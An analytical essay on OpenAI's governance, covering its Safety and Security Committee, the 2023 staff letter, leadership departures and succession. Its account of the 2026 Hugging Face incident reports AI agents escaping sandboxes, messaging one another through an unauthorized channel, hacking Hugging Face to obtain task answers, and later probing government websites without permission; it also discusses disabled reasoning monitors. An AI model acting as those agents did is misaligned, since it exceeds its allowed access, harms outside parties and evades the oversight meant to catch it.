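OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024 with Altman as its leader, which made it a strange sort of check on him. He still led it when Nakasone joined that June. In September, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee with authority to delay launches. Kolter became its chair. He told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), that its four members dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to humanity's existence.

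The board's hardest test was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the outside world. About 1,200 exchanged messages and files through an unauthorized channel, and around 700 took part in the attack, mostly to find answers to the problems OpenAI had set them.

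The committee's part in this depends on who knew about the warning signs, and when. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the sequence:

1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access that it should not have had. The leaders who handled the trouble in July did not know about the board or understand its importance.
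2. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided that the test did not have to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.
3. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. The security team repaired and rebuilt it, and testing resumed within days.
4. From 10 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its own models to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

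At each point, employees decided whether to carry on. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so there were probably incidents to report. Part-time directors can't be expected to supervise individual tests, but a safety committee should hear about repeated escapes from containment.

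An outside investigation might have settled the matter. But OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to analyze only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period was long enough to show how the agents organized the attack, but it left out May and June, when somebody should have warned the directors.

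The SSC appears in OpenAI's account only after the attack. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the SSC would oversee the company's review and that managers were regularly briefing the committee on new controls, which were slowing research. In August OpenAI admitted that the incident "should never have occurred". It had switched off its monitors of the models' written reasoning for these tests, and it calculated that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. In the most serious cases, staff now have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false before they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI's August post included no rule about when to tell the directors.

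This looks uncomfortably like November 2022, when the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. A lack of candor from Altman is not obviously to blame this time, since the warnings did not reach even the managers who were dealing with the July outage. But the committee can use its power only over matters it hears about, so its willingness to stand up to Altman matters little if it first learns of a danger after the damage is done.

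OpenAI did slow down afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would hold back development until it had the right safeguards. It also paused part of the training of its latest models, which it said caused significant cost and delay. Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that a pause should last until the lab meets reasonable safety standards.

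The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. By then OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the company had significantly strengthened its protections, but Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising them. The Preparedness Framework had called for an update before any model reached the critical level, so that the safeguards would be in writing first, but OpenAI classed Astra as critical without making that update.

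If the committee has an approval right over such decisions, it must have accepted this one. OpenAI has not said whether the members voted, what they asked for, or whether any objected. Christiano had no part in the decision as a director because he joined six days later.

Later that month OpenAI paused training again after finding that agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. This was the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 28 September the company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns that it credited to its own researchers and not to the committee. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

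### Has the board ever overruled Altman?

The closest thing to a documented case is still Kolter's testimony that the committee had formally requested two delays. He added that "many other times" its questions, or its requests for more data before a final review, had delayed a model. He testified in May 2026, so he cannot have meant either Astra model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

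In July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was postponing its open-weight model, one that anyone could download and run, because "we need time to run additional safety tests". PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) noted that it was the second postponement that summer. The board's safety committee may have insisted on the extra tests, or Altman may have decided on them before any director asked, and his announcement doesn't show which.

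No public record shows the board or the committee stopping Altman from doing something he was known to want to do. There are at least three possible explanations, with very different implications.

The directors may agree with Altman. He has publicly called for the industry to slow down and warned that companies lack adequate safeguards for their most capable systems. If he means it, the committee will seldom need to overrule him on safety. The directors may also share his view that OpenAI needs huge contracts and a stock-market listing. In that case, their decisions so far don't show what they would do if they disagreed with him.

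Another possibility is that the directors get their way in private. Good directors often do, because a chief executive who hears that the chair won't support a plan has good reason to drop it before a vote. Kolter's account of questions that led to delays fits this well. He also said that the committee had met no pushback, which OpenAI's defenders can fairly cite as evidence that managers respect its authority. But the committee could also have met no pushback because it had never asked for anything painful, such as withdrawing a profitable product or holding back a release while a rival launched.

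Or the directors may be too weak to resist. The best evidence is that OpenAI released Astra before updating its own policy, and that there is no sign the committee has its own staff. The *OpenAI Report Card* also criticizes OpenAI for breaking up safety teams whose work a committee would rely on, although OpenAI denies disbanding one of them, the preparedness team (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

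Kolter testified under oath, and his testimony makes it unlikely that the committee is completely passive. It probably has some private influence on routine safety questions. The record gives much less reason to think that the board would defy Altman over something he cared about deeply, and none of the three cases required it to. The WilmerHale inquiry came after he had returned, nobody has shown that any director objected to the Cerebras contract, and he himself favored slowing down after the Hugging Face attack.

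OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the date, the model and the reason for each of the two formal delays. If Altman had already promised a launch date and the committee made him miss it, that would be evidence of independence. Even a sentence on whether management had argued against the delay would help. The company could publish all of this without revealing how the models work.

Christiano's presence may make future disagreements easier to see. He has one vote on the committee and none on the company's board, so he can't stop much by himself. But he has said publicly that OpenAI is not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that people should judge it by "externally verifiable behavior and results". If he resigned and said why, OpenAI would find it hard to dismiss him as uninformed or hostile, because it described him as an independent voice when it appointed him. Altman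 and the other directors presumably knew this when they accepted him.

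## Whether the staff would side with the chief executive again

If six directors voted to dismiss Altman, they would still need people to run OpenAI. In 2023 nearly all of the employees threatened to leave, and the board agreed to reinstate him the following day.

### The letter of 20 November 2023

In their letter, which Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023) printed in full, the employees accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee the company. They wanted Altman and Brockman back, and they wanted every director to resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and follow the two men to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone. They said they would do this "imminently", but the word "may" left each of them free to stay.

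The letter had around 500 names at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Wired counted 738 by 5:10 that afternoon in New York. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave the latest count, reporting that 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed by the end of Monday. Other reports give totals between 737 and 745, probably because people were still signing. The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). By these later counts, only about 20 to 35 employees had not signed.

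Sutskever signed the letter while he was still a director, so he was demanding his own resignation along with the other directors'. Shortly before the letter came out, he had posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

### Why almost everyone signed

Some employees were loyal to Altman. Pachocki and two other researchers resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Three days later Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that unless Altman and Brockman returned, "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". The resignations are better evidence of loyalty than Brown's statement, because the three researchers gave up their jobs without knowing whether anyone would follow them.

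Others may have signed because the board had treated them badly. Much of the letter is about the directors' behavior rather than Altman's merits. The employees complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their accusations, despite many requests, and had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her. An employee with no strong feelings about Altman could have agreed with these complaints.

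The staff also had a financial reason to support Altman. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. His dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he came back. Altman said at Davos that a walkout would have destroyed everyone's equity, but that doesn't rule out this motive. By Monday many employees must have expected their shares to lose most of their value if he stayed away, and threatening to leave was then the best way to protect that value. Someone who cared only about money would have signed the letter and hoped never to have to carry out the threat.

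Microsoft's offer made signing much safer, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want to sign. Pressure from colleagues probably mattered too. Some staff stayed up all night debating what to do, and more than 200 people added their names after the first 500 or so. At least 19 of the roughly 68 employees missing from a leaked copy of the letter with 702 names later left OpenAI (about 28 percent), compared with at least 24 of the first 505 signers (about 5 percent). People leave jobs for many reasons, but the gap suggests that some of those who signed late, or not at all, had doubts that aren't visible in the near-unanimous total.

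Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had a motive to discount a letter that called for her resignation, but the fear would have been reasonable. If the board gave in, Altman would again be in charge of everyone at OpenAI, including anyone who had refused to sign. If it did not, he would be in charge of the people who followed him to Microsoft. An employee who expected most colleagues to go could therefore expect to work for Altman within a month either way.

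We can't tell from the letter how much each motive mattered, because the signatures look the same whatever the reason for signing. The letter also combined several demands, so nobody could sign it to ask for an explanation without also asking for Altman's return. And colleagues could see who had signed, which gave even employees who disagreed a reason to join in. Nobody held a secret ballot with separate questions about Altman and the board, which would have been much better evidence.

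### How a threat to leave became a veto

The board controlled OpenAI's models, code and contracts, but it could not make employees stay. California, where most of the staff lived, enforces almost no agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so OpenAI's researchers and engineers could take their knowledge elsewhere. If a few hundred of them had quit together, the directors could have been left with a company that could not improve its products or perhaps even keep them running.

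A threat like this becomes stronger as more people sign it. Suppose an employee would rather stay at OpenAI without Altman than move to Microsoft, as long as at least half of her colleagues stay too. She sees 505 names on the letter, about two-thirds of the company. If she believes they will leave, too few colleagues will remain for her to want to stay, so she signs too. Her signature gives the next undecided employee another reason to sign. Support for the letter can therefore go from a solid majority to near-unanimity in a day, even if many of the later signers would have accepted a new chief executive.

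The directors never found out how many people would have left. Moving 770 people to Microsoft would have been complicated, and some would surely have changed their minds once they saw the terms. But the board could have tested the threat only by risking the company. Fortune (2023) concluded that the prospect of a brain drain finally ended the attempt to remove Altman. In effect, the employees had a veto over the choice of chief executive, although no bylaw gave them one.

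The staff could use the same veto against a chief executive. If several hundred researchers told the directors they would leave unless Altman gave up a plan, or his job, the directors would face the same danger of losing the company, and they would have the legal power to meet the demand. In 2023 the board had the power to dismiss Altman but lacked the staff's support. He would find it very hard to resist a board and staff that agreed.

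Employees would find it harder to organize against Altman than they did to organize for him in 2023, though. Senior executives were on their side then, and Murati signed first, so people took little risk by passing the letter around. This time their managers would report to Altman, and he could dismiss the leaders before they had collected many signatures. Employees would also need somewhere to go together. Rival labs would gladly hire OpenAI's best researchers, but people leaving one at a time for different companies put less pressure on a board than 700 signatures on one letter. They would need a leader too. Pachocki, who resigned in support of Altman in 2023, is now OpenAI's chief scientist and would be a natural choice, but he may also be one of the hardest people to turn against Altman.

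### A larger staff with more to lose

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in early 2026 and reportedly planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Even if nobody from 2023 had left, more than four in five of those 4,500 would have joined since Altman's return. They were not at the company that weekend, and most of them probably have no personal tie to him. To match the 97 percent who signed in 2023, organizers would need almost 4,400 signatures.

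This makes another near-unanimous letter less likely, but employees could block Altman's dismissal without one. A few hundred people who know how to train the largest models could do more damage by leaving than several thousand in sales and support. A board planning to dismiss him would therefore need to know what that smaller group thought, which could differ a lot from what the average employee thought.

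The employees' shares are also worth much more. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), reported that in August 2026 OpenAI finished buying about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion. Staff had sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion, and $1.5 billion in a 2024 sale. The August purchase alone comes to about $1.5 million for each of the 4,500 employees, although former employees received some of the money and the rest was certainly not shared equally.

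An employee who has already made a few million dollars from these sales can afford to resign over a principle, or can stay calm while the board looks for a new chief executive. But most employees probably still hold shares, whose price depends on OpenAI's plans for a stock-market listing. If the directors dismissed Altman just before the listing, they would endanger a payday that the staff were expecting, as they did in 2023. If a scandal about Altman endangered that payday, the same employees would have a financial reason to want him gone.

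OpenAI's management also has some influence over when employees can sell their shares, because sales organized by the company are their main way to get cash before a listing. Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought the shares in earlier sales, but in August OpenAI bought them itself. After a listing, employees could sell on the open market, subject to the usual waiting periods. They would then depend less on management's goodwill, and unhappy employees could leave quietly without giving up most of their wealth.

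### Exit agreements and whistleblowers

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Altman said he had not known about the provision on canceling equity, and critics accused him of lying. OpenAI dropped the terms within days, said it had never taken anyone's vested shares, and released most former employees from their promises.

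The agreements probably don't explain many of the signatures in November 2023, since employees usually saw them only when they left. They matter more because they limited what the directors and the remaining staff could find out. A researcher who left because she distrusted Altman would have put her savings at risk by warning either group.

The following month, 13 people, most of them former OpenAI employees, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Six signed anonymously, including all the current OpenAI employees. The letter asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, create an anonymous way to report concerns, let employees go public, and promise not to retaliate. Seven months earlier, almost the whole company had openly signed a letter criticizing the board. The contrast suggests that employees felt it was much riskier to criticize management.

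Part of what they wanted is now law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and pass reports to their directors at least quarterly. It also bars developers from punishing employees who work on safety for telling the authorities or certain colleagues about a specific danger of catastrophe. The law might have helped with the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. It would probably have done little for Murati in 2023, because most of her complaints were about chaos and conflicting promises, which it does not cover.

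### What employees have won from management since

Employees at OpenAI have challenged its leaders several times in 2026, though on a far smaller scale than in 2023. In February, the US Defense Department was pressing AI companies to lift certain restrictions on its use of their models. Employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to keep refusing to let the models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* described the letter as support for Anthropic, which had refused both uses. As employees signed, Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

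But Altman was already negotiating with the Pentagon, and he announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reported that nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed the letter, about 2 percent of the staff. By March it had almost 900 signatures from the two companies, Fortune (2026) reported, and Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, had left over the dispute. The employees did not stop the deal, but they may have made it harder for Altman to drop the limits he had endorsed in public. Nobody can check this without seeing how the military uses the models.

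Employees did better in a dispute over political donations. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that supports pro-AI candidates. The group expected another $25 million from them in early 2026. Many employees thought OpenAI's leaders were using the donations to try to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's connection to the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

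On 1 June OpenAI published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, had previewed it for the staff, as Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Ten days after the statement, Brockman told the staff in a message that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more money. Employees had also been disappointed by OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Around the same time, OpenAI dropped that support and endorsed a much stricter bill.

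This was a success for the employees, but they may not deserve all the credit. Stan (2026) noted in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the super PAC had expected the second payment in the first quarter, so it was already late when the employees confronted Lehane. Some employees were still not satisfied. In July, seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that favors stricter safety rules, as Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. The donation was also Brockman's own money, and OpenAI could give it up without delaying a product or losing a customer.

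Far more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary. Of its 1,171 signers across the industry, 394 worked at OpenAI, roughly 9 percent of the staff. But the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) that OpenAI's own account backed the aim. Pachocki was also among the signers. The statement is good evidence that hundreds of employees worry about speed, but since Altman agreed with them, it is poor evidence that they would defy him.

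Unlike the 2023 letter, neither *We Will Not Be Divided* nor *Pacing the Frontier* contained a threat to resign, so managers could ignore the employees with little consequence.

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). CBS News (2026) reported that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust". Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable.

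The researchers gave their side in an open letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms as they understood them. They wrote that Balesni had discussed the work with board members and senior executives. They also said that Wang had already asked IT to remove her access to an executive's inbox when she accidentally opened a sensitive email there, and that she reported it within minutes. OpenAI has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge who is right.

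Whoever is right, colleagues who saw the dismissals may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders or directors. The three said this was already happening, though they were no longer there to see it. They addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, and asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. SB 53 offers limited help because it protects reports to the authorities and within the company, but not conversations with an outside research group.

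They closed their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan that employees had posted in 2023 when they wanted Altman back.

If the directors dismissed Altman tomorrow without explaining why, most of the staff would probably object again, and the people who train the models might well threaten to leave. If they published evidence that he had hidden a serious danger from the safety committee, the staff would more likely split. A split would be enough for the board, because even without the approval of most employees, it needs only enough of the important ones to stay that the rest have no reason to expect the company to collapse.

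## What the loss of dissenting leaders changed

Somebody would have to tell OpenAI's directors that Altman had hidden something before they could show it to the staff. In 2023, most such information came from Sutskever and Murati. Both left in 2024, as did several leaders of OpenAI's safety research.

### What a board needs from senior colleagues

OpenAI's directors have other jobs and learn about the company mostly from what its managers prepare for them. A chief scientist or chief technology officer hears Altman's promises firsthand and can compare what he tells different executives, as Murati did over the GPT-4 Turbo review. The board can't use that knowledge until someone risks their career by passing it on, as Sutskever did. If the directors then dismiss the chief executive, they need someone who understands the company well enough to run it immediately.

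The 2023 board seemed to have all of this help. Sutskever even told Altman himself, over a video link to a Las Vegas hotel, that the board had fired him, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine's account of the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Murati was to run the company during the board's search for a permanent successor, which OpenAI said was already under way. This last step failed because Murati would not defend the decision and the directors apparently had no other insider ready to take over.

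### Who left, and what they said

| Leader | Job | Left | Known challenge to Altman or OpenAI | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | May 2024 | Wrote the 2023 memo | A "personally meaningful" project |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment | May 2024 | Disputed the company's priorities | That dispute |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | September 2024 | Complained to Altman and supplied evidence for the memo | Her "own exploration" |
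| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on AGI readiness | October 2024 | Said no lab was ready for artificial general intelligence | Independence and limits on publishing |
| Fidji Simo | Head of products | July 2026 | None known | Illness |
| Brad Lightcap | Former chief operating officer | August 2026 | None known | Starting something new |

Only Leike said he was leaving mainly because he disagreed with OpenAI's leaders. He said he had argued with them about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

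Sutskever, who had announced his own departure a couple of days earlier, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence "that is both safe and beneficial". Six months before, he had told the directors that Altman was creating an environment unfit for that. He may have changed his mind, but OpenAI's exit agreements still gave departing employees a strong reason not to criticize the company, and his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion by the 2026 trial.

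Murati gave no hint of dissent when she left either. Altman responded to her departure by calling the work of running OpenAI's teams relentless and all-consuming (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). She could plausibly have left because she was exhausted or because she wanted to start a company, which she did within months. But her later testimony showed that she also had long-standing complaints about Altman, so a polite farewell is poor evidence that a leader had none.

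Brundage's case is harder to classify because he was objecting to the state of the whole industry more than to Altman. In a passage quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for artificial general intelligence, and neither was the world. He added that he did not think this was controversial among OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI told CNBC that it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry, NBC DFW reported.

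The departures of 2026 mostly look routine. Simo had a relapse of a neuroimmune illness. Denise Dresser had been chief revenue officer for eight months when Brockman phoned to tell her that her time was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Nobody has shown that any business leader who left this year had challenged Altman.

Many of the researchers below these leaders also left. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence were still at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had become a critic of the company, said that nobody had coordinated this and that people were "individually giving up". The group is small enough that counting or excluding a few people who worked on related topics could change the numbers a good deal.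 It is also hard to say how unusual the losses were without similar counts for the safety teams at Anthropic or Google. AI researchers change jobs often, and an outsider can't tell from a departure whether someone left in protest or for a better offer. Still, ordinary turnover probably doesn't explain the loss of almost half a specialist group within months.

### What happened to the safety teams

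Within days of Sutskever and Leike leaving, OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, the team they had led, and moved its work into other research groups. The company had created the team less than a year earlier to find ways to control AI much smarter than people, and had publicly promised the team 20 percent of the company's computing power. Leike wrote that in recent months his team had been "struggling for compute". Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argued that OpenAI had evidently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously.

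Dissolving the team doesn't prove that, because many companies would merge a team that lost both its leaders in one week. The shortage of computing power is better evidence, because Leike's team faced it while he and Sutskever were still in charge, and OpenAI had made a specific promise about it.

In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team, which had studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, and moved its members to other groups. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage resigned soon afterwards, citing Brundage's departure and the team's breakup. Losing a leader can therefore weaken a safety group further by persuading the remaining staff that they could do more elsewhere.

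The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four such teams dissolved in roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI disputes that it dissolved Preparedness, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI shut the team down at the end of July 2026 and gave its work to senior staff in existing groups. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not deny dividing the work this way. OpenAI says the team still exists because the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

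The *Report Card* also says OpenAI dissolved Preparedness right before the Hugging Face attack. If the Financial Times's date is right, OpenAI dissolved it about two weeks after the attack, so the dissolution can't have helped cause the attack.

Whether anyone at OpenAI has an overall view of the danger matters more to the directors than what the team is called. Even if each specialist reports an acceptable risk in one field, someone has to notice that a model good at both hacking and improving itself might be more dangerous than either report indicates. Constantin thought no single team now had that overall view. Jain may well have it, but she is one person with several specialists under her, and she is further from the board than her title suggests.

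Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left that month. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). News of the change came out on 10 July, the day OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The timing was surely a coincidence, but it meant that OpenAI's safety organization was changing leaders during the worst incident in its history.

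Putting safety inside research should help safety staff hear about problems sooner, since they work beside the teams training the models. But it also means that an executive responsible for the pace of research helps decide which warnings go further up. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that Altman gave up direct supervision of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centers. This makes the head of safety less directly dependent on him. It also means he could honestly be unaware of a problem, and directors who rely on him for information would be unaware of it too.

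Before she left, Murati oversaw research, products and safety together, and often had to settle arguments between cautious researchers and commercial staff (Fortune, 2024). In one case, the safety testers had only nine days to examine the GPT-4o model before its launch. A director who wanted to understand such a dispute could have asked Murati, who had heard both sides. Glaese now oversees research and safety while Brockman runs the products, so Altman is probably the first person up the hierarchy with authority over both.

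### Whether another challenge could start inside OpenAI

Sutskever, Murati and Lightcap, who were all sources for the 2023 accusations, have left. Pachocki, now chief scientist, and Kwon, still chief strategy officer in June 2026, also figured in those accusations but stayed. Neither is known to have complained to the board, and Pachocki sided with Altman in 2023.

OpenAI still has people who could raise an alarm. Murati was a loyal executive, not someone hired to dissent, and her job let her notice that two accounts did not match. Whoever does that kind of job today might notice the same thing. Many of OpenAI's researchers have also signed public warnings about the speed of AI development, and Jain was willing to say publicly that a model wasn't ready. OpenAI has replaced most of the leaders who left with people who see similar evidence.

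Altman is now the only employee on either of OpenAI's boards. In 2023, Sutskever was a director as well as chief scientist, so he could approach the outside directors as a colleague, help them plan, and cast the fourth vote to remove Altman. A chief scientist with the same doubts today would have to go over Altman's head to the outside directors, and would have no vote even if they agreed.

Kolter and Christiano make it easier for staff to bring concerns to the directors. Both could follow a technical complaint without a 52-page memo, and Christiano may still know some of the people who would bring it from his years at OpenAI. California's anonymous reporting channel also gives more junior staff a way to reach the directors. The *Report Card* notes that the California memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly. Independent staff could ask questions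 without waiting for an executive to raise a concern, but there is still no public sign that the committee has any.

The dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, however, could discourage employees from raising concerns. One of the three, Balesni, had discussed his work with board members. If OpenAI's account is true, the dismissals had nothing to do with those discussions. But an employee thinking of approaching Christiano doesn't know whose account is true, and would be taking a risk either way. OpenAI probably still has people who would notice if Altman misled the board, but fewer who are senior enough to be believed and secure enough to speak up.

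### What departures cost Altman

Departures can also restrain a chief executive, because he loses talent, may gain a competitor and can no longer control what his former colleagues say. All three have happened at OpenAI. According to 中国企业家杂志, Hao's book reports that after the 2019 deal with Microsoft, some people on Dario Amodei's team thought Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. Their concern resembles the complaints of 2023. Amodei and several colleagues later left to found Anthropic.

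Leike joined Anthropic in 2024. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a lab that says it will release no product until it has built a safe superintelligence. Nvidia announced in July 2026 that it would invest $5 billion in the lab. Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in its first large funding round.

Altman must regret some of these losses, and they give him a reason to keep his best researchers happy. But he can do that with money, computing power or promotions, without letting anyone overrule him. A new competitor may also make him hurry rather than take more care. And people who leave don't always want stronger boards. After watching a board's decision nearly destroy OpenAI, Murati set up Thinking Machines, where she holds a weighted vote that gives her a majority on board decisions.

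Information from former employees has had clearer effects. OpenAI dropped its harsh exit terms within days of press reports that drew on people who had left. The board also created the Safety and Security Committee later in the month Leike resigned. The resignations may have prompted it, but Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* that OpenAI announced the committee together with the news that it was training a successor to GPT-4, which would be reason enough to create it. If the committee was a response to Leike, it was a weak one, because Altman was among its first members.

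Leike did not get what he asked for. OpenAI broke up his team, and there is no public evidence that it delivered the promised share of computing power. Brundage's departure did not visibly change policy either. OpenAI seems to have responded to former employees when the complaint was embarrassing and easy to fix, and much less when it concerned how the company divided computing power between safety and products.

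The most damaging information also came out slowly. The public learned what was in Sutskever's memo almost two years after the dismissal, and only because Musk sued and his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath. A director deciding whether to trust Altman in the week of the dismissal could not have waited that long.

Leaving has become easier for new employees. OpenAI cut the time they must wait for their first shares from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished the wait that December, according to 中财网's *OpenAI二号高管因病离职 Altman急寻IPO接班人* (2026). A researcher who comes to distrust the leadership in her third month can now resign and keep the shares she has earned. This makes the threat of departures a little more serious, but she is also more likely to leave before she is senior enough to give the board useful information.

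Christiano left OpenAI's staff in 2021, built a reputation elsewhere, and returned five years later as a director. Altman can't fire him, a protection no OpenAI employee has. But one return hardly makes up for the people who left, and the directors invited him only when two states required them to add somebody.

### Who could replace Altman

In February 2026 Altman told Forbes that he ultimately wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system. He argued that if the aim was to build AI able to run companies, OpenAI should be no exception (Agarwal, 2026). The board could hardly use this plan in an emergency. OpenAI does not appear to have published any other succession plan, although its board may have kept one private, as boards often do.

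Until this summer Simo was the obvious candidate. She had taken Instacart public, served on OpenAI's board, and then run its products, with the finance, operating and product chiefs reporting to her. After she became a part-time adviser, Brockman took over the ChatGPT business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). He had already taken on other responsibilities as executives left. The newsletter author Parekh (2026), summarizing a report in The Verge, wrote in *AI* that by late August Brockman was running nearly all of the commercial side and answered only to Altman. Parekh thought OpenAI was deliberately preparing for its stock-market listing by replacing several celebrated executives with one operator.

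Brockman helped found the company, knows its engineering and now runs its daily business, so he would be a sensible replacement if Altman fell ill. But he would be a very poor choice if the board dismissed Altman, because he resigned within hours when it did so in 2023. "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant," he told CNBC this year. Directors who removed one of them would have to expect to lose both, and Brockman runs far more of the company than he did in 2023.

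The remaining candidates each have a drawback. Pachocki leads the research, but he too resigned over Altman's removal. Chen knows the research organization, but not the company's finances or its dealings with suppliers. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, joined in 2024, so she took no side in the fight over his removal. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, could step in from the board, but he already runs another company.

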